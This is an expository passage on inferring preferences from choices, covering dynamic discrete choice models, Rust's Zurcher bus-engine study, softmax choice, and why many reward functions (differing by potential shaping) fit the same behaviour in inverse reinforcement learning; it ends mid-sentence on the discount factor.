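# Forward-looking human choices and the problem of separating immediate reward from anticipated value

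## How a choice combines immediate reward and anticipated value

People make forward-looking choices partly for the sake of what will follow. Someone might pay a high price now for a durable car that will give years of use, or give up some pleasure by ordering the healthier of two lunches for better health later. Each choice combines an immediate gain or loss with what the person expects to come of it. An observer who sees only the purchase or the order doesn't see how much each consideration contributed.

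The observer may be an economist studying the demand for cars or an AI system trying to learn what its user wants. Both have to infer wants from choices, and quite different wants can lead to the same choice. One person may order salad because they like it, while another dislikes it but orders it because they worry about their blood pressure. An assistant that mistakes the second person for the first will keep ordering them salad even after their blood pressure has come down.

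Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from sequences of such choices. Computer scientists call the corresponding task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL infers the reward from a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a known reward. Dynamic discrete choice and IRL both start with the same description of a person making decisions over time.

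### The parts of a decision

The state, s, is the situation a person is in, and the action, a, is what they choose to do in it. The immediate reward, r(s,a), is what the person gains or loses at once from the action. The price of a car, for example, counts as a negative reward. The action leads to a new state, s', which the person usually cannot predict with certainty, so the description also includes the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action.

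The discount factor, γ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a person puts on reward one period later. Some economists write it as β or δ. Reward two periods away gets the weight γ², and so on. With a monthly γ of 0.9, a benefit a year away counts for about 28 per cent of the same benefit today. Economists call a person with γ = 0 myopic, because that person considers only immediate reward.

The state value, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the person expects from state s onward. An action leads to some next state, and the discounted value of the states it may lead to is its anticipated value, γ E[V(s')], where E stands for the average over possible next states. Adding the immediate reward gives the action value, which drives the choice:

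Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

When someone buys a car, the immediate reward r includes the purchase price, and the anticipated value V(s') includes the later years of driving and the car's resale price. When someone chooses lunch, r is how the food tastes.

Suppose the immediate reward is 1 for the salad and 3 for the burger. The salad leads to a state worth 10 and the burger to a state worth 7, and γ is 0.9. Then Q is 1 + 9 = 10 for the salad and 3 + 6.3 = 9.3 for the burger. The person orders the salad, although they would enjoy the burger more.

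If nothing else influences the choice, the value of a state is the value of the best action in it, V(s) = max Q(s,a). V therefore depends on itself, because every Q includes the V of later states. This relation is Bellman's equation. To solve it, one starts with any guess for V, calculates every Q from that guess, takes the best Q in each state as the new V, and repeats. As long as γ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the only V that satisfies the equation. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that this is very slow when γ is close to 1, which is why most applied work uses faster related methods.

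The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much higher or lower an action's value is than the value of the state in which the person takes it.

### Why choices look random

This description implies that a person always makes the same choice in the same state, but real people's choices vary even when every part of the state that an observer can record is the same. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) shows this in the maintenance records of a city bus company. If mileage alone determined replacement, the company would replace every engine at the same critical mileage. Instead, it replaced engines at anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Shum's *Lecture notes*, for an economics course, give a simpler example in which two engines have both run 20,000 miles, and the manager replaces one and keeps the other.

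Rust explained the apparent randomness in people's choices by including influences that the person sees and the observer does not. For example, the mechanic has reported a strange noise, or the salad looks wilted today. If ε(a) is the sum of such influences on action a, the person picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The observer can predict this choice only as a probability, even though nothing about it is random to the person. Rust objected to the more obvious statistical approach of adding an error term to the predicted choice. He considered it inconsistent because the model first assumes that the person chooses optimally and then has them depart from the optimum at random.

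The probability of each choice depends on how the unseen influences vary. A convenient assumption is that each unseen influence ε(a) is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve also used to model the largest of many measurements. With mean zero and scale 1, a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x + c))), where c is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

The rest is a short calculation. Let S be the sum of exp(Q(s,b)) over all actions b open to the person. The best total on offer lies below x only if every action's total does, and the probability of that is the product of one Gumbel term for each action. The exponents add up, so the product is

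exp(−S · exp(−(x + c)))

This is another Gumbel distribution with the same spread, and its mean has moved to log S. Before the day's influences are known, then, the person can expect to get log S out of being in state s:

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), with the sum running over the actions a

To find how often action a comes out on top, take the chance that its total equals x while every other total lies below x, and add this up over all x. With the substitution t = exp(−(x + c)), that becomes the integral of exp(Q(s,a)) · exp(−S t) for t from zero to infinity, which equals exp(Q(s,a)) / S. Hence

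P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)), with the sum running over all actions b

This is the softmax choice rule, which economists know as the multinomial logit formula. Daniel McFadden used it in the 1970s for one-off choices with no future to consider. Rust added the anticipated value to Q and left the rest of the formula unchanged.

In the lunch example, a gap of 0.7 between the action values means that the person orders the salad about 67% of the time and the burger about 33%. The state value is 10.40, slightly above the 10 that the salad alone would give, because the person can switch to the burger on days when the unseen influences favour it. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives log P(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so the advantage of an action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. The advantage is −0.40 for the salad and −1.10 for the burger. Every advantage is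 negative under this rule because V already includes the benefit of being able to choose.

An observer who has counted those hundred lunches can infer the gap of 0.7 in action value, but can't tell from the count alone how much of it comes from immediate reward and how much from anticipated value. If the observer assumes that the person thinks only about taste, the observer will wrongly conclude that the person likes salad more than burgers by 0.7, when the person actually likes it less by 2. In general, many different rewards fit any given pattern of choices.

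We also have to choose the scale of the noise, because it can't be inferred from choices. If the unseen influences were twice as strong and all rewards twice as large, the person would choose in exactly the same way. We set the scale to 1 from here on, so rewards are measured in units of the noise. Converting them to dollars requires a price from outside the choice data.

All this rests on three assumptions, which researchers make partly because they keep the formulas simple. The unseen influences add to the reward, they are drawn afresh in every period, and they affect the next state only through the action. A bus with a bad gearbox that troubles the mechanic month after month breaks the second assumption. Rust tested for such persistence by checking whether last month's decision helped to predict this month's once mileage was known. It did not in his most uniform group of buses, but it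 clearly did in the other buses and in the whole sample. He thought lasting differences between individual buses were the likely reason.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust's study became the standard first example of a fully estimated model of this kind, and economists still teach with it. It modeled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the Metropolitan Bus Company in Madison, Wisconsin, who had more than twenty years' experience in the job. Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and the workshop diary for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated his model on the 104 most recently acquired buses, which supplied 8,156 monthly observations.

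Every month, for every bus, Zurcher could keep the engine or replace it with one that his workshop had rebuilt. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, x, which Rust divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. Keeping the engine costs c(x) that month, which includes maintenance, fuel, insurance and whatever Zurcher thought a breakdown on the road would cost in lost passengers and goodwill. Replacing the engine costs a lump sum, RC, and sets the mileage back to zero. As with the durable car, replacement means a large loss today in exchange for lower costs for years.

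Rust had no records of the running costs, and the value of goodwill would not appear in any ledger, so he tried to infer c from Zurcher's choices. He could infer only how costs change with mileage, because adding the same constant to the cost of both actions would not change any choice. He therefore set c(0) to zero. The unseen influences on Zurcher's choices could be a failed component, a driver's report that the bus is running well, full service bays, or a rebuilt engine that happens to be ready.

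Rust first used the odometer readings to estimate how far a bus travels in a month. In the full sample, a bus stayed within its 5,000-mile step in 35 per cent of months, moved up one step in 64 per cent, and moved up two in about 1 per cent. He assumed that Zurcher's own expectations matched these frequencies, which economists call rational expectations. He then chose values for the replacement cost and the slope of the running costs, solved for V at every mileage, computed the softmax probability of a replacement, and calculated how probable Zurcher's actual decisions were under those values. A search routine adjusted the values and repeated these calculations until that probability stopped rising, and a last round adjusted all the estimates together. Rust called the method the nested fixed point algorithm because it solves for V inside the search. Testing one set of values took about four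 minutes on an IBM personal computer of the day.

The estimates explain why Zurcher replaced the engines of his 1979 buses about 57,600 miles sooner than those of his 1975 buses, even though a replacement for the newer model cost about 25 per cent more. According to the fitted model, he expected running costs to climb more than twice as fast on the newer buses. Rust converted the estimates to dollars using the average replacement cost of $9,499. He calculated that monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses (the coefficients in his table give nearer $3.90) and by $1.70 on the older ones.

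These figures come from a forward-looking version of the model, with a monthly γ of 0.9999. Rust also fitted a myopic version with γ = 0, in which Zurcher replaces an engine only when this month's costs justify it. A forward-looking manager will pay for an engine to save a few dollars a month because the savings continue for years, but a myopic manager would do so only if this month's running costs were enormous. The same replacements therefore imply running costs that rise much faster with mileage in the myopic version, where the estimated slope for the whole sample is about 27 times as steep. With Rust's dollar conversion, the myopic estimates for the newer buses give a rise of about $126 a month for every 5,000 miles. A bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would then cost some $7,500 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine, compared with $225 more in the forward-looking version.

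The forward-looking version also fits the decisions better. On the whole sample, the standard test of myopia gives a statistic of 12.78. If Zurcher were myopic, a value that large would arise by chance about four times in ten thousand. Rust's table gives a probability ten times as large. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, recomputed the probability and re-estimated the model from the original records. He also found that the original program had rounded mileage up instead of down, which distorted the months with a replacement. Correcting the error raised the statistic only to 12.94. The evidence is weaker on the two subsamples, with chance probabilities of 3 per cent for the newer buses and 5 per cent for the older ones.

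How much this test proves about Zurcher's foresight depends on how the model lets running costs vary with mileage. The results above assume that costs rise linearly. Rust also tried other cost functions, and the advantage of the forward-looking version disappears as the function becomes more flexible. The table gives the log-likelihood of the replacement decisions in the whole sample, with values closer to zero indicating a better fit.

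| Assumed shape of running costs | Forward-looking (γ = 0.9999) | Myopic (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.25 | −306.64 |
| Square root | −299.31 | −302.70 |
| Quadratic | −297.94 | −299.33 |
| Cubic | −296.52 | −296.41 |
| Any function of mileage | −261.64 | −261.64 |

With a cubic cost curve, the myopic version fits very slightly better, and with no restriction on the costs, the two versions fit exactly equally well. Rust concluded in a footnote that nobody can infer the discount factor from these data without prior knowledge of the reward function. Economists call such a discount factor "not identified", meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would leave more than one possible value for it. Even with linear costs, moving γ from 0.9999 to 0.98 hardly changed the fit, because a higher replacement cost and a lower discount factor both lead to later replacements, so a change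 in one estimate could offset a change in the other.

Rust's confidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore rested largely on two other pieces of evidence. First, a myopic Zurcher would have made the same choices only if running costs were absurdly high for a bus garage. Second, Rust showed Zurcher curves of the chance of replacement at each mileage, as implied by the different versions of the model, and asked which described him best. Zurcher picked curves that level off at 7 or 8 per cent a month beyond 350,000 miles, which come from the forward-looking versions with straight-line or square-root costs. The myopic curve passes 20 per cent by 450,000 miles. Rust could hardly have settled the matter from the records, because very few engines got beyond 300,000 miles.

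### Two fields, nearly the same equations

Researchers in IRL derived the softmax rule differently. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the IRL problem to machine learning in 2000, partly to obtain rewards for training machines. It is hard to write down a reward function for clearing a table, but people can demonstrate the task. Early methods that required the expert's behaviour to beat every alternative by a clear margin worked poorly when demonstrations were uneven. In papers from 2008 and 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random pattern of behaviour that matches the demonstrations on average, so as to assume nothing that the data do not support. They measured randomness by entropy, the average of −log P(a|s).

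In effect, this treats the person as valuing randomness in their own behaviour. They choose the probabilities of their actions to maximise average action value plus entropy. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so Q(s,a) − log P(a|s) must be the same for every action. The probabilities are therefore proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), which is the softmax rule again, and the maximum sum is log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), Rust's formula for V.

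The lunch example shows why the two accounts agree. The person orders the burger on a third of days, when it has some benefit the observer cannot see. That unseen benefit averages 1.10, or −log 0.33. For the salad, which they order more often, it averages 0.40. The average over all lunches is 0.63, which equals the entropy of a 67 to 33 split. The economist treats this amount as good reasons that the observer missed, while the entropy account treats it as a liking for variety. Rawat and Rust doubt that the entropy account works as psychology, since it is not clear why anyone should care how random their own behaviour is. They mention one possible defence, that entropy stands for the cost of gathering information before choosing, but that argument covers single choices and does not carry over easily to sequences.

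Other researchers read the randomness as error. In Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, the softmax rule describes a person who sometimes fails to take the best action. But the action values come from the plain Bellman equation, which assumes the person will make no such errors in future. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) uses Rust's model to learn rewards from recorded human choices. It includes Gumbel influences that the person sees and the learning algorithm does not, and describes the result as bounded rationality. It defines the value of a state as the average of its action values, leaving out the unseen influences. The equations of the two fields are therefore close, but V can differ. In the lunch example, with the later states held at the same values, V is 10.40 on the economists' definition, 10 in Bayesian IRL,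 and 9.77 on Li, Yang and Wang's definition.

We can't tell from the person's choices which reading is right, but anyone who means to act on their behalf needs to know. Suppose an assistant takes the burger off the menu. If the person chose the burger by mistake, removing it raises their average from 9.77 to 10. If they had reasons for choosing it on those days, removing it lowers their average from 10.40 to 10. This section follows the economists in defining V as the logarithm of the sum, though most of what follows about immediate reward and anticipated value doesn't depend on that definition.

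### Why an observer wants the reward

An observer can guess what someone will eat for lunch tomorrow just by counting what they ate in the past. Economists call such a summary of behaviour a reduced-form model. The machine-learning equivalent is imitation learning, which copies what people do in each state without modelling their reasons. Neither method requires the assumption that people choose well, which is an advantage, but both become less reliable when circumstances change in ways the records do not cover.

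The price of replacing an engine had barely changed over the years, so Zurcher's records could not show directly how he would respond to a different price. Rust's fitted myopic and forward-looking models predict different responses. At the actual parts cost of $4,343, they predict the same number of replacements because Rust fitted both to the same records, but the myopic model predicts more replacements at lower prices and fewer at higher ones. A city budgeting for more expensive engines would therefore get quite different forecasts from the two models, even though they fit its past records about equally well.

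Policymakers often need such extrapolation. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues on Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world and has seldom changed it. Because the tax had varied so little, the researchers estimated what Danish households want from cars and then computed how they would buy, keep and sell them under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off while raising revenue and cutting emissions. Purchase records don't measure welfare, so the claim that citizens would be better off depends on the estimated preferences.

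A reward can also be more compact than a description of behaviour. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google, showed this with recorded trips from people using navigation. The states were about 200 million road segments, and the actions were turns. What a driver does at a junction depends on where they are going, so a table of behaviour would need separate entries for every destination, but a preference for smooth surfaces or fewer hills stays the same wherever they go. The researchers could therefore estimate and store one reward for each segment, and let an ordinary route-finding program add up the rewards along the way for any request. The program then works out the anticipated value of a turn afresh for each journey.

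Google's team counted a recommendation as accurate when it matched the traveller's actual route exactly. Compared with a hand-designed method based on travel time and penalties, accuracy rose by 15.9 per cent for cars, from roughly 43 to just under 50 trips in a hundred, and by 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers. In 2026, Rawat and Rust still described this work as the largest published application of IRL they knew of. Route planning is an easy use for an inferred reward, however, because the reward only has to rank the routes between two points correctly. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same routes, so their method has to impose extra conditions to settle on one. Even half a million perfectly matched trips might still not show whether travellers enjoy the road along the river or only expect it to lead to a faster one.

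## Why many reward functions fit the same choices

Two people visit a dealer who sells a durable car and a cheap one. The first wants a car for the driving. Buying the durable car gives her −10 now, and driving it gives her 20 in the next period. The cheap car gives her −4 now and 12 from driving. Then the episode ends, and neither car has any further consequences. With γ = 0.9, her action values are

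Q(durable) = −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8

Q(cheap) = −4 + 0.9 × 12 = 6.8

Under the softmax rule, this gap of 1.2 means that she buys the durable car 77 per cent of the time.

The second person enjoys buying cars but does not care about driving them. Allowing for the price, buying the durable car gives him 8, buying the cheap one gives him 6.8, and driving either gives him 0. He expects nothing from the next period, so his action values are also 8 and 6.8, and he too buys the durable car 77 per cent of the time. The dealer's sales records would look the same for both people, even though the immediate reward for buying the durable car is −10 for her and 8 for him.

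For any pattern of choices, an observer can assign each state any value and still find a reward function that fits the choices perfectly.

### From choice frequencies to action values

Suppose the observer has enough records to know the probability of every action in every state, and write π(a|s) for that probability. Under the softmax rule, its logarithm is the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). Subtracting the logarithms for two actions in the same state removes V(s) and leaves

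log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

In the dealer example, the logarithm of 77/23 recovers the gap of 1.2. Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller. It saves a lot of computing because it uses simple counts of what people did instead of solving for V repeatedly, as Rust's method does. Rawat and Rust note that this loses some precision, because errors in the counts carry over into the estimated rewards.

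The inversion gives differences between action values within one state and nothing more. If the two action values were 108 and 106.8, the buyer would still choose the durable car 77 per cent of the time. Nor does the inversion compare one state with another, and that is the comparison the observer needs. The gap at the dealer's has two parts:

1.2 = (difference in immediate reward) + 0.9 × (value of owning the durable car − value of owning the cheap one)

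The parts are −6 and 7.2 for the first buyer and 1.2 and 0 for the second. To tell which pair is right, the observer would have to know how much better it is to own one car than the other, but nobody at the dealer's chooses between owning one and owning the other with everything else equal.

Watching the buyers after they leave the dealer does not help. In the example, an owner can only drive, so the probability of driving is 1 whatever the rewards are. If owners could also sell, the frequency of sales would show how driving compares with selling for each type of car owner, durable or cheap. It would not show how the two types of owner compare, and the reward from selling would be another unknown.

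Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a problem with n states and k actions in each, so the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in a state must add up to 1, so each state supplies only k − 1 independent probabilities, or n × (k − 1) in total. The observer therefore has n fewer independent probabilities than rewards to find, one fewer for each state. In the car example, there are four rewards to find, two for buying and two for driving, but only one informative probability. The shortfall is three, one for the dealer's showroom and one for each of the two states of ownership.

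The same count explains why the myopic and forward-looking versions of Rust's model fitted Harold Zurcher's bus engine replacements equally well when running costs could vary freely with mileage. With 90 mileage steps and two actions, there are 180 rewards but only 90 probabilities. Rust assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a new engine has no running cost, which left 90 unknowns. That is just enough to fit the probabilities exactly at any given discount factor.

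### Every reward function that fits

Cao and colleagues go on to describe exactly which rewards are left. They give the observer everything except the reward: the choice probabilities in every state, the probabilities of moving from state to state, the discount factor and the scale of the noise. Writing out Q in the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), gives

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s)

and moving the terms around gives

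r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]

So an observer who knew the state values could read off the reward at once. The records do not contain the state values, however, and Cao and colleagues prove that any function v of the states can take their place. For every choice of v, the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

produces exactly the observed choices.

To prove this, we can choose any v, define r by the formula, and assume for now that the person values each later state at v(s'). The value of action a is then r(s,a) + γ E[v(s')], which equals log π(a|s) + v(s) because the last term of the formula cancels. Its exponential is π(a|s) × exp(v(s)). Summing over all actions gives exp(v(s)), since the probabilities add up to 1, and taking the logarithm gives v(s). Hence v satisfies the equation that defines the state value, V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)).

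No other function satisfies the equation for this reward. Suppose another function V did, and let d be the largest gap between V and v in any state. The action values computed from the two functions would then differ by at most γd, and so would the logarithms of the sums of their exponentials. Those logarithms are V and v, so d is at most γd. Since γ is less than 1, d must be 0. The person with reward r therefore values the states at v. The advantage of each action is log π(a|s), so the person chooses as the records show.

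Together, the two steps give a complete list of the fitting rewards, one for each function v. For the first car buyer, v is 8.26 at the dealer's, 20 when owning the durable car and 12 when owning the cheap one. For the second, the values are 8.26, 0 and 0. The values of v don't have to be plausible. If the observer sets the value of owning the durable car at −100, the formula gives a reward of 98 for buying it. This buyer would enjoy the purchase enormously and then suffer terribly from owning the car, but would still buy the durable car 77 per cent of the time.

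In a problem without a last period, raising v by the same amount c in every state raises every reward by (1 − γ)c. The person is then better off by the same amount whatever they do, so no comparison between actions or between states changes. Any other change to v matters, because it changes which states the person seems to want to be in. Problems with a last period, like the car example, have the same ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that the formula still holds with a separate v for each period, and that only the value at the end has to be given.

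### Moving reward from one period to another

Take two rewards from the list, r₁ and r₂, with state values V₁ and V₂. Both fit the same choices, so subtracting one formula from the other removes log π. Writing Φ for V₁ − V₂, what remains is

r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, and Φ is the potential. In the car example, the potential is 20 for owning the durable car, 12 for owning the cheap one, and 0 at the dealer's and at the end. Applying it to the first buyer's rewards gives

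buying the durable car: −10 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 8

buying the cheap car: −4 + 0.9 × 12 − 0 = 6.8

driving the durable car: 20 + 0 − 20 = 0

driving the cheap car: 12 + 0 − 12 = 0

These are the second buyer's rewards. Shaping has added the discounted value of the pleasure of driving, 18 or 10.8, before the driving starts, and subtracted the pleasure when it starts.

A person entering a state receives γ times its potential. One period later, they lose the full potential, but discounting multiplies that loss by γ, so the two amounts always cancel. Over a whole path, only the potential of the starting state does not cancel. The person loses that amount whichever path they take, so it cannot affect their choices.

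Ng, Harada and Russell's result concerns people or machines that always take the best action, and it holds regardless of how actions lead to states. In one particular environment, though, two rewards can lead them to behave the same way without differing by shaping, as Cao and colleagues point out. Under the softmax rule, rewards that give the same behaviour always differ by shaping, as the subtraction above shows. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the softmax result to states and actions that vary continuously, such as speed or position. There too, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by shaping, apart from differences in situations that never come up.

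The potential in the car example depends on where each purchase leads, so the two buyers would choose differently from each other if the durable car were no longer durable.

### A perfect fit without any foresight

The simplest choice of v is zero everywhere, which reduces the formula to r(s,a) = log π(a|s). This reward fits the records perfectly, and it describes a person with no anticipated value, since every state is worth zero. In the car example, the reward is −0.26 for buying the durable car and −1.46 for buying the cheap one. The reward for driving either car is 0, because an owner drives with probability 1 and log 1 = 0.

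The table shows four of the reward functions that produce the same choices.

| Reward function | Buying durable | Buying cheap | Driving durable | Driving cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer, who wants to drive | −10 | −4 | 20 | 12 |
| Second buyer, who likes buying | 8 | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaginary buyer who suffers at the wheel | 98 | 6.8 | −100 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the choice probability | −0.26 | −1.46 | 0 | 0 |

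Rawat and Rust call log π(a|s) the "trivial estimator" of the reward, because an observer can compute it from any records and learns only how often the person took each action in each state. Under this reward function, a person who saves for thirty years and then retires would be someone who likes putting money into a savings account. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the observer has correctly divided the action value into immediate reward and anticipated value, or that the person looked ahead.

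Cao and colleagues think that many users of IRL have tacitly assumed this kind of myopia. Their methods take the probability of a path to be proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Cao and colleagues read this as making each action's probability proportional to exp(r(s,a)), with no term for the future. The criticism is fair if the person discounts later rewards. But if γ = 1 and every action has a certain outcome, forward-looking softmax behaviour leads to the same formula for paths, because each intermediate state's value is added once and subtracted once, so only the values of the start and end states remain.

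Some researchers have tried to build the separation into the learning algorithm. Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains one neural network to represent the reward and another to represent a potential, and adds them together according to the shaping formula. The potential is meant to absorb the anticipated value, leaving the immediate reward in the first network. Rawat and Rust report that Fu and colleagues proved this works, up to a constant, when the outcome of every action is certain and the reward depends only on the state. If the reward can also depend on the action, a change in one network can offset a change in the other, so different versions fit the training data equally well. The proof doesn't cover either car buyer, because each buyer's reward depends on which car they buy, even in the same showroom.

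### Why more records of the same kind do not help

With a hundred recorded visits to the dealer, the observer could estimate the gap in action value with a standard error of about 0.24. With ten thousand visits, the standard error would fall to about 0.024. The two buyers' rewards for buying the durable car differ by 18, but more visits would not help the observer tell which is right, because both imply a gap of exactly 1.2.

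Cao and colleagues make the same point for records of any length. Under the softmax rule, people have some chance of taking every available action. If they can also get from every state to every other, a long enough record contains each combination of state and action as many times as the observer likes. The observed frequencies then approach the true choice probabilities and the true probabilities of moving between states. The proof above already took these probabilities as known, and many reward functions still fit the choices.

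More detailed records also leave the rewards undetermined. Suppose the dealer starts noting whether each buyer has children. Every state splits in two, and the observer learns new choice probabilities. But each new state adds one more unknown reward than it adds independent probabilities, so the number of missing facts grows with the detail of the description.

Behaviour near a deadline can be an exception. Suppose someone makes the same kind of decision every week until a known final week, and the observer assumes that the immediate reward from each action never changes. If the person behaves differently in the last week than in the tenth from last, only anticipated value can explain the difference. Cao and colleagues, building on a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues, prove that records of such behaviour determine the reward up to a constant if the observer also knows the value of the final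 state and the available actions lead the person through a sufficiently varied mixture of states. Among other things, there must be some date at which the person could be in any of the states. The car example does not meet this condition because a buyer can be at the dealer's only in the first period and can own a car only in the second.

Assuming that the reward stays constant over time lets the observer compare people who face the same immediate reward but different futures. This comparison makes it possible to separate immediate reward from anticipated value. Cao and colleagues show that records from two sufficiently different environments, or from people with different discount factors, can separate the two for the same reason.

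### What choices without noise reveal

An observer learns less from a person who always takes the best action than from one whose choices vary. If the first car buyer bought the durable car every time, the observer could infer only that its action value was at least as high as the cheap car's. The gap could be 0.01 or 1,000. When she buys the cheap car 23 per cent of the time, the observer can infer the size of that gap.

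In the car example, a reward function is a list of four numbers. Noise-free choices rule out the half of all such lists in which the cheap car has the higher action value. The softmax frequencies narrow the remaining half to lists with a gap of exactly 1.2. Infinitely many reward functions still fit, including all four in the table.

In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked a similar question about automatic control systems: could someone work out what a controller was minimising from its behaviour? Cao and colleagues explain that noise-free behaviour shows only that the observed actions are among the best available. A reward that is the same for every action in every state satisfies this condition, because all actions are then equally good. So does a reward that gives some positive amount to whatever the person did and zero to everything else. The clear margin that early IRL methods required was one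 rule for choosing among such rewards.

To get the extra information from noisy choices, the observer must assume a distribution for the unseen influences. A frequency of 77 per cent implies a gap of 1.2 only if those influences follow the Gumbel distribution. Another distribution would give a different gap, and the observer cannot tell from the frequency alone which distribution is correct.

### The same result in economics

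Economists had stated the problem before Cao and colleagues described the full set of rewards. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller, a 1994 work by Rust, and a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. In the economists' version, choices alone do not identify a person's "structure", which consists of the discount factor γ, the reward function and the beliefs about what follows each action. The shaping formula assumes that the observer already knows the discount factor and the beliefs, so it describes only the ambiguity in the reward. Not knowing γ adds to the ambiguity.

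Economists have responded by restricting the reward until only one candidate is left. One way is to assume a formula with few parameters, as Rust did when he let running costs rise in a straight line with mileage. Another is to fix the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state, which supplies exactly the n missing facts. Rawat and Rust warn that this second assumption is "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor fits the observed choices just as well as a model with the right one. The same problem arises with any restriction that only picks out one of the rewards that fit. But a restrictive formula such as a straight line can fit badly, which gives the observer some warning.

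### What recent theory adds

Many reward functions can fit the same choices. Recent work in statistics studies how many records an observer needs to find this whole family of reward functions, or one particular member of it.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed rule to choose one of the rewards that fit the same choices. Their method first estimates the choice probabilities and takes their logarithms, which gives the myopic reward described above. It then considers every reward that shaping can produce from this one and selects the one with the smallest average squared value, giving more weight to states and actions that occur often. Exactly one reward satisfies the rule, so the error of an estimate is well defined.

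Their theory covers behaviour that continues indefinitely, but the same rule is easy to apply to a single episode at the dealer's. It assigns rewards of about 0.15 to buying the durable car, −0.51 to buying the cheap one, 0.14 to driving the durable car and −0.46 to driving the cheap one. The purchase then accounts for 0.66 of the gap of 1.2, and anticipated value for 0.54. The rule gives this same division for both buyers and is wrong about both. The true division is −6 from the purchase and 7.2 from anticipated value for her, and 1.2 and 0 for him. The rule favours small rewards spread evenly over the two periods, but nothing about either buyer makes such rewards more likely. Belomestny and colleagues state that their rule selects a representative of the family and does not remove the ambiguity.

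They contribute a guarantee about accuracy with a limited number of records. If a model with a fixed number of parameters can describe the choice probabilities exactly, the squared error of the estimated representative shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. The records come from one long run of behaviour, in which each state tends to resemble the one before, so the guarantee is based on fewer effective observations when the person's situation changes slowly.

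If the observer assumes only that action values vary smoothly with the state, learning is slower. With d measurements describing the state and action values of smoothness m (roughly, how many times they can be differentiated), the squared error shrinks as N to the power −2m/(2m + d), apart from logarithmic factors. For four measurements and a smoothness of 2, a hundred times as many records reduce the squared error only about tenfold. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this power of N in general. This limit applies even if the observer knows the correct v, so it reflects the difficulty of estimating the choice probabilities and adds to the ambiguity in the reward.

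Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as a road's length and its number of hills. The observer knows the features and has to find the weights. Their method looks for the weights under which the recorded behaviour falls least short of the best possible behaviour, counting variety in the choices as part of the benefit. They prove that the squared error in the weights and the mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour both shrink in inverse proportion to the number of recorded paths, so a hundred times as much data reduces them about a hundredfold. Under earlier guarantees for IRL, the error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of paths, so the same increase in data reduced it only tenfold. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have not yet tested their result in experiments.

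Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee for the weights depends on the assumption that any change in the weights changes behaviour. This excludes the ambiguity, because no two sets of weights can then differ by shaping. Where the assumption fails, they say, the analysis still applies to the combinations of weights that do affect behaviour. It fails in a model of the car buyers with separate weights for buying the durable car and for driving it, because raising the reward for driving by 1 and lowering the reward for buying by 0.9 leaves the action value at 8. An observer who only wants to predict more visits to the same dealer can ignore this, because every set of weights in the family gives the same predictions.

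A more restrictive model can produce an estimate that converges but is wrong. Suppose the observer takes the purchase rewards of −10 and −4 from the price list and knows that the durable car will cover 50,000 miles in the next period and the cheap one 30,000. The only unknown is w, the value to the buyer of driving 10,000 miles. The durable car's action value then exceeds the cheap one's by −6 + 0.9 × 2w, which equals 1.2 when w is 4. The estimate of w converges to 4 equally quickly for both buyers. This is correct for the first buyer, who gets 20 from 50,000 miles and 12 from 30,000, but wrong for the second, who gets nothing from driving.

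## Car purchases and the discount factor

The last section took the discount factor as known, but the dealer's sales records don't contain it. Suppose an observer somehow knows that the first car buyer gets 20 from driving the durable car and 12 from driving the cheap one, but assumes that her γ is 0.5 instead of 0.9. To match her action values of 8 and 6.8, the observer has to infer these immediate rewards:

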